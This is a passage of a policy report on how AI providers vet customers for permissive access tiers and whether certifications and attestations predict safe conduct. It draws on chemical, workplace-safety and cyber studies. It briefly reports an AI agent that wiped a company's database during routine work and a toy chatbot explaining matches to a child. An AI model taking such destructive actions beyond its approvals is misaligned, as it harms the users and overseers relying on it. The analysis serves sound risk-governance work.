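Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. If the insurer qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier immediately while its Red Team application is pending. If Anthropic refuses the application, the insurer keeps any lower tier it already has and can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

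Applicants for Specialized Access have to show that they are authorized to test critical systems and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government and sets no target time for completing the review. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

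After approval, the insurer's administrator still has to turn on access by assigning the tier to a separate workspace or role, and may add only people from the team named in the application. In Claude Console, Anthropic's control panel for developers, every administrator of the organisation also counts towards the 75-user limit. If the insurer exceeds this, all its workspaces lose access to the tier until the number of users is back within the limit.

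From December 15, 2026, organisations in the Defense Access tier will also need phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will stop accepting static or long-lived API keys from them. It recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's software proves its identity and receives a credential that soon expires. Careless storage can then do less harm, because an old credential left in a customer's code will no longer work.

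Anthropic can enforce this rule because it controls which credentials its service accepts. The Console lists the requirements that a workspace doesn't meet and keeps the workspace inactive until the administrator has met them. For the two higher tiers, the administrator must already turn off API keys in the Console. Anthropic can't enforce the requirements for background checks or the insurer's laptops this way, so it relies on the attestation for those.

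### Different proof for different applicants

What an applicant for Red Team Access has to show about itself depends on what kind of organisation it is.

An established testing firm needs only one of four credentials, in its own name. It can be a CVE Numbering Authority, which can assign entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, or a full member of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Alternatively, it can show a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in CVE, or an accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses testing firms.

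A smaller firm without any of these must meet four requirements. Its business registration must be at least a year old, and it must have public information about its testing services. At least two of its testers must have certificates in offensive security, such as OSCP. It must also provide proof of work done in the past year, which can be a client's reference, a test report or a statement of work, with confidential details blacked out.

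The insurer's in-house team has to prove more about its company. It first needs evidence of a security programme, which can be the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty (a standing offer of money to outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The insurer gives the team's name, lead and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It can show skill with the testers' certificates, their published research or talks, or a redacted report of an earlier test. A government red team provides the same things, except evidence of a security programme.

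These items fall roughly into groups by what they are evidence of, though Anthropic doesn't sort them this way and some fit under more than one heading.

| Item | Who provides it | Mainly evidence of | Attested or checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name, address, registration number; administrator's ID | Everyone | Identity | Checkable against registers and the ID |
| Sector registry listing | In-house teams at critical infrastructure operators | Identity | Checkable in the registry |
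| Description of the security work | Everyone | Purpose | The applicant's word |
| Confirmation that someone with authority approves each test | In-house and government teams | Purpose and commitment | Attested |
| Login, device and network controls; background checks | Everyone | Commitment and competence | Attested, though Anthropic can enforce the rule on keys |
| Cybersecurity section of the annual report | In-house teams, as one option | Commitment | Anyone can read it if it is public, but the company wrote it |
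| Bug bounty at least 12 months old | In-house teams, as one option | Commitment | Checkable on the bounty's public page |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | In-house teams, as one option | Commitment and competence | Checkable with the issuer |
| Offensive security certificates | Small firms; in-house and government teams, as one option | Competence | Checkable with the issuer |
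| Published research, talks or a CVE credit | Established firms (the credit), in-house and government teams, as one option | Competence | Checkable in public |
| Accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE Numbering Authority status | Established firms, as one option | Identity and competence | Checkable in public lists |
| Redacted test report, statement of work or client reference | Small firms; in-house and government teams (the report only), as one option | Purpose and competence | Hard to check without contacting the client |

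Within each requirement, some alternatives are much stronger evidence than others. A bug bounty is strong evidence of commitment, because the company has been paying outsiders to find its security flaws for at least a year. A section of the annual report is much weaker, though a listed company that lied in it would risk legal trouble. An in-house team could meet its whole list with documents its own company wrote: the annual report, the confirmation about authorised tests, and a redacted report. Anthropic warns that meeting the list doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer who saw only such documents could presumably ask for more.

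Established firms can also qualify on little evidence, such as a recent CVE credit, which shows that somebody at the firm found one security flaw. Anthropic asks these firms for less, perhaps because they are easy to identify and have reputations to lose.

Most of the evidence of competence shows skill at breaking into systems. This makes the stated purpose more believable, since few people would spend years earning certificates and giving conference talks as a cover. It is weaker evidence that the team manages risk carefully, since a skilled tester may still run an agent without proper limits on a live payments database. A redacted test report comes closest to showing such care, if it describes the limits the team worked within and what happened when something went wrong.

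### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now offers trusted access for security work under the name Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive tasks such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but Red is limited to approved organisations and a few individuals who have it as an exception.

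The tiers also differ in which models become more permissive. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but an organisation needs Red to reduce them on GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model that OpenAI sells to the public. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. For the newer GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires a separate approval and verifies the organisation's security set-up before granting access. Daybreak therefore has a third level, above Red, as Anthropic has Specialized Access above its Red Team tier.

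Any employee can start an organisation's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may then ask for further information. It publishes much less than Anthropic about which documents it accepts, so these documents can only be sorted roughly.

| What OpenAI may ask for or require | Mainly evidence of | Attested or checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Information to verify identity and trust | Identity | Checkable, depending on the document |
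| The account in which the applicant will use Daybreak | Identity | Checkable in OpenAI's own records |
| The defensive work the applicant wants to do | Purpose | The applicant's word |
| The organisation's cybersecurity capabilities | Competence | Depends on what the applicant supplies |
| Agreement to the Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids unauthorised or malicious work | Purpose | A promise |
| The security set-up for GPT-6 Cyber | Commitment and competence | OpenAI verifies it |

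As part of that set-up, the organisation must send its API requests to GPT-6 Cyber from approved internet addresses, so a thief with a stolen key would also need to get into the organisation's network. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in May for its most permissive models, individuals had to turn on stricter account security from June 1, while organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. OpenAI can presumably see whether an individual has changed an account setting, but it can't check a company's login system as easily, and there it accepted the company's word.

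When OpenAI decides what to allow, it considers identity, risk and intended use, and also how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last factor concerns benefit, so an organisation that maintains widely used software might do well on it without being more careful than others. Accepting more risk may be reasonable where the benefit is larger, but a provider that combines the two in one judgement may lose track of how much risk it has accepted. The World Bank's single risk class has a similar weakness.

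OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. Reviewers can cite a rule like this when they turn down a large customer, but only figures on refused applications would show whether they do.

Anthropic's published list is detailed, so honest applicants can prepare and small firms can learn exactly what they lack. Dishonest applicants can also learn what to forge, which is probably why Anthropic prefers evidence that a third party holds. OpenAI publishes only a general list. Forgery is harder to plan when the specific criteria are unpublished, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers treat similar applicants alike.

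### Programmes for the life sciences

In biology, the fear is that a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI asks for different institutional evidence in this field, and much of it concerns the risk of a dishonest employee at a respectable laboratory.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations that want to use its main models for work such as vaccine development or genomics. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research purpose must fit the institution's mission.

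The form also contains statements about the institution's safeguards. These cover policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel. They also cover controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The institution agrees to tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

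Several of these security measures also indicate an institution's commitment. Without a reporting channel, a junior researcher who suspects a colleague can do little, and a named person with real authority could stop the work. But the institution only attests that these measures are in place, and OpenAI relies on contractual consequences to deter false statements. An institution that gives misleading information, or fails to report a change, is in material breach of its contract. It also has to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms. Applicants agree to provide further documents on request, before and after approval, so OpenAI could check more.

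A second scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, comes closer to the way Sartomer assessed buyers of its chemicals. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Biosafety controls, which prevent accidents with dangerous organisms, are part of a laboratory's capacity to manage its own risks. OpenAI doesn't state what standard they have to meet. Accepted institutions get more detailed answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but weapons-related requests remain blocked.

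Anthropic has been slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In late August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, its Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields had to use Opus models. The same announcement describes a subscription plan for scientists, for which Anthropic verifies that the buyer is a principal investigator, or the equivalent, at an academic or non-profit institution. The buyer can then add the rest of the laboratory. Anthropic checks only identity and affiliation, and passing the check doesn't unlock the blocked topics.

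Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is intended to give professionals access to restricted capabilities through Mythos 5.1. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. The announcement explains who the programme is for but doesn't list the biosafety or security evidence that a laboratory must provide.

### Vetting in developers' safety frameworks

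Entry rules on a help page can change quickly, as the October revision of Anthropic's programme shows. Developers could make a more lasting promise to vet customers in their safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. One framework mentions KYC screenings for heavy users, but commitments in these documents tend to be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34 per cent.

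Most of the twelve developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps. A promise to vet customers "as appropriate" would commit a developer to very little. It would also be hard to violate, which matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

The frameworks also contain little about who is responsible for risk inside the developer. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies have written down, and some may do more in practice. Still, a laboratory that OpenAI asks to name the person overseeing its access could reasonably ask who is responsible for risk at OpenAI.

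### What the programmes do not assess

Even when it vets security teams, Anthropic focuses less on accidents than on misuse and theft. It prohibits mass destruction of data in every tier, and the controls that applicants attest to mainly make it harder for an outsider or a dishonest employee to misuse the access. Its list of evidence for Red Team Access does not include how the team supervises an AI agent during a test, whether the team records the agent's actions, or how it would restore a system the agent had damaged. A SOC 2 report might cover some of this for the whole company, but the team can qualify without one.

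Most customers never apply to these programmes. An organisation applies because it wants the model to do something that a safeguard would otherwise block. Anthropic's cyber tiers change only its cyber safeguards, and its safeguards in other fields and general usage policy still apply. The second insurer, whose agent has an administrator's password and no logs, has no reason to apply, because reading and paying claims doesn't look like a cyberattack or a request for a pathogen. It could run its agent on either company's models without showing a reviewer anything about its approvals, staff or incident plans. FoloToy's bear would have gone unreviewed for the same reason. Usage policies also apply to ordinary deployments, but a customer can accept a policy without showing that it can follow it.

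Providers have a practical reason to concentrate on security and biology. A request for an exploit is usually recognisable, so an automatic filter can block it and direct the user to an application form. But the danger of a payments agent depends on its permissions and who supervises it, and these details may not appear in the text the model receives. To find the riskiest ordinary deployments, a provider would have to ask every new customer a few questions about what they were building, as Anthropic did with PIRG's testers, and then decide which answers to investigate further.

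## Do the indicators predict safe conduct?

Asking new customers about their safeguards is useful only if the answers help predict what the customers later do. No known public study tests this for AI by comparing a provider's vetting decisions with its customers' later incidents. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish describe what applicants must show, but not how approved applicants later behaved.

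Public incident reports can't fill the gap. Mai (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, notes that reports of AI-enabled crime rarely specify which model the criminals used or how existing defences performed. Without the model's name, outsiders can't trace an incident to a provider, let alone to that provider's file on the customer. Providers also disclose little themselves. OpenAI has described disrupting a surveillance operation it called Operation Peer Review, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that little is known about whether OpenAI's content classifiers worked.

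### The data a test would need

To let others test whether the indicators predict safe conduct, a provider would have to release an anonymised record for every applicant, including those it refused. Each record would need to show what evidence the applicant gave, which items the provider checked, how it rated the applicant's commitment and competence, and how risky the deployment was before safeguards. It would also need to include the provider's decision, the amount of use that followed, and any incidents and how they were discovered.

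A provider can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have had accidents, because they never use the capability. If it refused everyone without a tested incident plan, it could never learn from its data whether incident plans matter. It could instead compare customers that barely passed with those that barely failed and kept a lower tier of access, or admit some borderline applicants at random and monitor them closely.

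Incident counts are also hard to compare, because customers with good logs find more of their incidents. The provider would have to look for incidents the same way for every customer, for example by inspecting a random sample of deployments.

The sample would also have to be large. Suppose one customer in 100 has a serious incident each year, and the rate is half as high among customers with a given indicator. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need about 4,700 customers with the indicator and as many without it. Project Glasswing, with roughly 200 partners, is far too small, but Azure OpenAI, with over 18,000 customers, would have been large enough.

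### A signed promise in the chemical industry

Until somebody releases such data, the nearest evidence comes from industries that have used similar indicators for decades. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required every member to follow the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members assessed themselves each year, and the chief executive signed the result. In *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards, von Knebel reports that the ratings ran from 1 ("no action") to 6 ("reassessing management practices"). In the 1990s the association required no outside check of these ratings and expelled nobody for failing to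 comply. Membership was therefore much like a customer's attestation of commitment that the provider never verifies.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members polluted less. They used emissions data that plants had to report to the US government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

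Firms that were dirtier than expected for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That check had little statistical power because it depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully have shown a customer a large improvement without being any better than its competitors.

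Firms choose whether to join the programme, which is a weakness in this study and in almost all research of this kind. If they join because they find pollution hard to cut, a simple comparison will make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too. But pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. Conditions at a firm's other plants can therefore provide variation in membership that has nothing to do with the plant under study.

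On this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average, and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase evidently depends on the data and the model, so it would be rash to attribute any particular increase to joining. But neither set of results gives a buyer reason to treat membership as a sign of lower pollution.

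The same two economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66. The larger estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* It also implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate for non-members. That is hard to believe, so the smaller estimate seems safer.

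A provider that screens customers has a further reason for caution, because a programme can make its members safer and still be a poor way to identify safe ones. The slides also give the raw rates, which were 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year among members and 1.12 among non-members. A buyer that used membership to pick out safer plants would therefore have picked the group with the higher accident rate, even if membership had made those plants safer. Some of the gap may reflect larger plants or more hazardous processes, which a provider would count as inherent risk.

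Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to who benefits. Preventing accidents cuts a firm's own liability and insurance costs, and senior managers can achieve a good deal by paying attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. If this is right, a similar promise from AI customers might be more reliable for accidents like the one at PocketOS, which lost its own database, than for harm to outsiders, which may even save the customer money, as when an insurer wrongly refuses claims.

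The slides give some evidence of how inattention appears to workers. In a survey of crew at Transocean, the drilling contractor, weeks before the 2010 BP oil spill, some 46 per cent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The result is suggestive, and a provider could put a similar question to the clerks who supervise an agent. But the survey covers one rig operator before one disaster, with no figures from operators that had no disaster, so it can't show how well such answers predict accidents. Clerks may also be less frank if they suspect that their manager will see their answers.

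### Adding an outside auditor

One objection to these studies is that nobody checked the members. From 2005, the trade association made outside certification a condition of membership. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

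Neither result proves that certification did nothing. Accidents serious enough to enter the records are rare, so a modest improvement could go unnoticed. But advocates of outside certification had reason to expect a visible improvement, and the scheme's design may help explain the disappointing results. Members could choose their own auditing companies, as von Knebel reports, and a firm with more than 40 sites needed to have only eight verified. The auditors were certifying a management system, and the association's current code on products, the American Chemistry Council's *Product Safety Code*, likewise consists of eleven management practices, such as leadership commitment and continual improvement, with no target for injuries or spills.

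King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants that Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing accident risk. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later wrote more generally in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have clear and impartial evaluation and somebody with the power to discipline members, but certification supplied at most the evaluation.

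An AI provider has some power to discipline customers because it can withhold a tier of access. A certificate that customers need to keep their access may therefore be better evidence of safe conduct than one they only display, but it may also attract more customers that want only the certificate.

### Certified safety management

Workplace safety certificates have the best record. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing workplace safety and is the basis of the newer ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records for 1995 to 2016 with government injury data on American workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After certification, their injury and illness cases fell by a further 20 per cent relative to a matched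 group.

The selection helps a buyer here. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21 per cent lower probability that a workplace would adopt a health and safety management system in the next two years. The certificate would therefore have indicated a safer workplace even if the standard itself had not improved safety.

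Bureau Veritas, which sells these certificates, overstates the research in concluding that it "eliminates all doubt" about their value. An association of certifiers supplied the certification data, and BSI, another certifier, puts the number of certified workplaces at only about 300. But the injury records came from the government, so the result is harder to dismiss than a survey of satisfied clients would be.

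A larger Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), is less encouraging. It used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Of these differences, only the one for fatal accidents was statistically significant in the simple comparison, and certified firms had the higher rate. This result probably deserves little weight, because a single death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000, so a handful of cases could produce the gap. Most of the gap also came from mining and manufacturing. Once the researchers allowed for sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents. But all these factors together explained under 5 per cent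 of the variation between firms, so the certificate would have been little help in predicting how any one firm would do.

In the Spanish data, certificates were also more common in sectors with more accidents. This doesn't contradict the American result, because careful builders may be more likely than careless ones to seek certificates, while builders in general seek more of them than schools do. A provider that compared all its certified customers with all the others could easily conclude that certificates were worthless or even a bad sign. To avoid that mistake, it would have to compare customers whose deployments carry similar inherent risk, such as two that both run payments agents.

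In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety improved after certification among 211 listed American manufacturers. It improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one step quickly affects the next. This may matter for AI agents, since one that can wipe a database in nine seconds is also tightly coupled, but it is a guess whether a finding about factories extends to them.

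There is less evidence on the other standards. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest, based on research on the environmental standard ISO 14001, that firms adopt it mainly to gain legitimacy and that its effect depends on how much managers and employees actually use it. A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found that ISO/IEC 27001, the information security certificate that Anthropic accepts from in-house red teams, had mixed effects on their technical security. ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023, and a study like the American one needs years of incident records from before and after certification.

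### Security controls and outside scans

Evidence about competence comes mostly from computer security, where firms with more security controls often report more attacks. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found this pattern among 993 Israeli firms in an official survey from 2020 and 2021. Many firms buy protection after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it to begin with. A provider that looked only at the raw figures might wrongly treat controls such as two-factor login as signs of risk.

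To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used a 2017 government directive on cyber defence. All 993 firms knew of it, and 384 said they had fully implemented it. The researchers assumed that these firms had mostly put their controls in place before the period in which the survey counted incidents. On that assumption, firms with more controls had fewer incidents, after allowing for size, industry and internet use. For the riskiest group, large firms with high revenues that used cloud services and sold online, adopting all six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80 to 42 per cent. The six were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

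These large effects rest on a small difference. Firms that had fully implemented the directive reported an average of 15.8 controls out of 20, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42 per cent of them had handled an incident, against 49 per cent. The method attributes the difference in incidents to the controls. If the firms that implemented the directive were also more careful in ways the survey didn't cover, that care explains some of the difference. This matters less to a provider than to an economist, because a provider wants to find careful customers and needn't know which of their habits prevent incidents. But a customer who installs the six controls only to pass a review may not become as safe as the figures suggest.

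The survey also relied on firms to report their own controls and incidents, and an "incident" could be an attempted attack that the firm dealt with successfully. A firm with poor monitoring might have missed attacks altogether. The survey excluded accidents, so it provides no evidence about errors such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

Timing also mattered in American hospitals. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which hospitals that spent more on security were more likely to have had a breach. In another they cite, by Kwon and Johnson, hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later. A provider should therefore find out when and why a customer adopted a control. A customer that started reviewing its agent's permissions at launch has given stronger evidence of foresight than one that started the week after a scandal, though the latter may have learned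 from it.

Outsiders can also observe some controls without asking. In work from 2015 that Gandal and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues collected data on publicly visible faults in organisations' network settings and on spam and other malicious traffic from their networks. They could use this data to predict which organisations would later report a data breach. The measures were crude, but the organisations hadn't prepared them for a reviewer. Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard now sell ratings based on this kind of research, so they benefit if people believe it is accurate.

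Cyber insurers that scan their applicants are well placed to go further, because they can compare questionnaire answers with scan results and later claims. Their published conclusions would call for some caution, since insurers earn money from selling policies and may want clients to buy particular controls. They also see only the losses their policies cover, and a customer whose chatbot harms a member of the public may never file a claim.

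### How an indicator loses its value

The safety certificate in the American study attracted careful firms, whereas Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. King and Lenox suggest that a poor performer might join so that, if something went wrong, it could cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Outsiders also find it harder to identify the worse firms when everyone in an industry adopts the same code. Joining could also save money. Von Knebel mentions insurance brokers that cut environmental liability premiums by up to 30 per cent, depending on how far a firm had implemented the codes, which gave firms that rated their own progress a reason to overstate it.

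The same thing could happen to a provider's checklist. In an invented example, 80 of 100 applicants are careful. Nine in ten careful applicants have a certain certificate, and so do three in ten careless ones. That makes 72 careful and six careless holders, so a provider that sees the certificate can be 92 per cent confident that the applicant is careful. Once the provider announces that the certificate counts, consultants start selling a quick route to it, and eight in ten careless applicants get one. None of these certificates is forged, and every auditor may have followed the rules. But there are now 16 careless holders, and the provider's confidence falls to 82 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent it would have without checking for the certificate.

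An audit is less reliable when the customer pays for it, because an auditor known for failing clients will probably have fewer of them. Even without corruption, an auditor can favor the client by interpreting a vague requirement leniently or examining the sites the client recommends. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe external audits of management systems as often ambiguous and unreliable. A provider could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself, or by repeating a few audits at random and no longer accepting certificates from audit firms whose clients do badly in the repeat audits.

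Publishing the criteria also makes them less predictive, though how much depends on the criterion. If applicants learn that reviewers like to see a section on AI risk in the annual report, they will write one. But publishing does little harm when the criterion is producing the log of a particular payment, provided the reviewer picks the payment, because the easiest way to pass is to keep logs.

### How far the results carry over to AI

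The strongest indicators are specific controls that were in place before any trouble and faults that an outsider can observe. A safety certificate is moderately useful for comparing similar deployments. A signed promise that nobody checks is the weakest indicator, and it may even attract the customers that most need to appear safe. This ranking roughly matches the one auditors use for reliability, but it rests on comparisons across different industries and harms, so it does not justify numerical weights.

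AI deployments also change faster than factories. The American researchers could follow a certified workplace for years because the work stayed much the same. Within a quarter, an AI customer may swap the model behind its agent, add a payment tool and double its number of users, so that an earlier certificate no longer describes the deployment. Evidence about the organisation, such as whether it fixes the faults it finds, should stay valid longer than evidence about a configuration.

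Most of the security research concerns outside attackers, so it supports Anthropic's rules on login and API keys better than it supports any claim about supervising agents. For example, two-factor login makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't stop an authorised agent from paying the wrong person.

The direct tests that seem most convincing have no record of predicting safe conduct. A trial with planted errors, for example, shows only how an insurer's clerks performed that week. A provider could repeat the trial eleven months later, when the clerks have a backlog and a new manager, to see whether those who did well are still reading carefully.

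## From evidence to an access decision

A provider has to answer every applicant, even when the evidence is uncertain, and refusing an applicant who would have used the model well also does harm. It can decide in five steps. It estimates the deployment's inherent risk, chooses how deeply to investigate, judges the customer's capacity to manage the risk, and estimates the residual risk. It then grants access, grants it with conditions, defers the decision, or refuses. Starting with inherent risk lets the provider decide how much investigation a case deserves before investigating. It also makes the provider write down what the agent could do wrong before an impressive applicant can make that seem unnecessary.

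### Inherent risk

The OECD ranks risks by likelihood and severity, and judges severity by scale, scope and irremediability. The table applies these factors to the two insurers' claims agent.

| Factor | Question | An OECD example | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave is the harm? | AI that determines the length of criminal sentences | Low for a small overpayment, higher for a family whose claim it wrongly rejects |
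| Scope | How many people does it reach? | Biased recommendations that end financial aid for thousands of families | Up to 100,000 claims a year |
| Irremediability | Can anyone put it right? | A chatbot that recommends self-harm | Mostly yes, since the insurer can correct a payment later |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? | A chatbot that a fifth of its users report for violent content | One claim in a thousand, on the invented figures |

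A provider shouldn't average the four ratings. A talking toy bear that explains matches to a child could lead to somebody being badly burned, even if few homes have one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into tiers, assigning each the highest tier that any one criterion indicates. The same rule would suit deployments.

One of its criteria is autonomy, on a scale from 0 (the system only responds to prompts) to 4 (it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment). At level 2 a system carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3 it acts for long periods with delegated authority. The first insurer, whose clerks approve each payment, runs its agent at roughly level 2, and the second runs the same agent at level 3. If a provider lowers the first insurer's inherent risk rating because of the clerks, it can't count them again later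 as a control. It is safer to rate the inherent risk of both agents as though nobody checked them.

### How deeply to investigate

To follow the OECD's advice on flagging high-risk sales, a provider needs a quick way to find them. The OECD suggests that companies that can't assess every AI system in depth use a short questionnaire for all of them, and a provider could give new customers a similar form. It could cover the uses the OECD lists as high-risk, which include companionship and mental health advice, particularly for minors, as well as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A single question about children would have flagged FoloToy's bear. Questions based on the list would probably have missed the agent that wiped PocketOS's database, because it was doing routine programming. The form should also include a question about what an agent can change or delete without approval.

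Screening of this kind looks manageable. Azure OpenAI once had 18,000 customers. If a provider of that size used the form to flag one in 20 for a ten-hour review (both figures are invented), the reviews would occupy about five people for a year. Reviewing every customer that closely would take about a hundred people. Some customers will answer the form carelessly or dishonestly, so the provider should also review a random sample of those it didn't flag.

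How much proof a provider needs also depends on what it hands over. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes four risk levels with stricter checks at each. At the second level, a developer might confirm an institutional email address. At the third, it would also verify the user's identity more firmly, for instance by video call, and look for a link to the scientific community. At the fourth, it would examine plans for a specific project. These checks apply to users who download the whole model. The requirements drop by one level for users who reach it only through the developer's service, because the developer can still monitor their use and keep its safeguards in place. The framework concerns legitimacy and misuse, but the same reasoning applies to a customer's capacity to manage risks, because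 a provider that can see and stop what a customer does needs less assurance beforehand.

### Capacity and residual risk

The reviewer next estimates how much of the expected harm the customer's controls would prevent. A simple model then gives the residual risk:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness of controls)

The first insurer faces 100 bad payments a year and its clerks stop nine in ten, so its residual risk is 100 × (1 − 0.9), or ten bad payments a year. The 0.9 reflects current competence, and whether it holds next year depends on commitment, so the reviewer should use a lower figure if managers seem likely to halve the team.

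Banks assess their own exposure to financial crime in much the same way, usually with ratings instead of numbers. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, advises them in its *Wolfsberg Risk Assessment FAQs* to judge both the design of a control and how it works in practice. Missing data may count as high risk. A bank with a fix under way may not lower its residual risk rating until the next assessment shows that the fix works. An AI provider could apply this rule to an insurer that plans to hire clerks in March, because the plan won't prevent bad payments in February.

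The formula fails when controls share a weakness. Suppose the first insurer adds an automatic check that catches 80 per cent of bad payments. If the check and the clerks fail independently, only two of the 100 bad payments get through. But if both rely on the agent's summary of each claim, a misleading summary can cause both to miss the same payment, and all ten that the clerks miss may get through.

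Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the error can be. They consider ten techniques for making AI safe, each of which fails one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) says that nuclear engineers require protective layers to be independent for this reason, and that failure probabilities are harder to assess for AI than for reactors. A reviewer can at least ask what single event would disable two controls. At the second insurer, misuse of the agent's administrator password could defeat both logging and approval.

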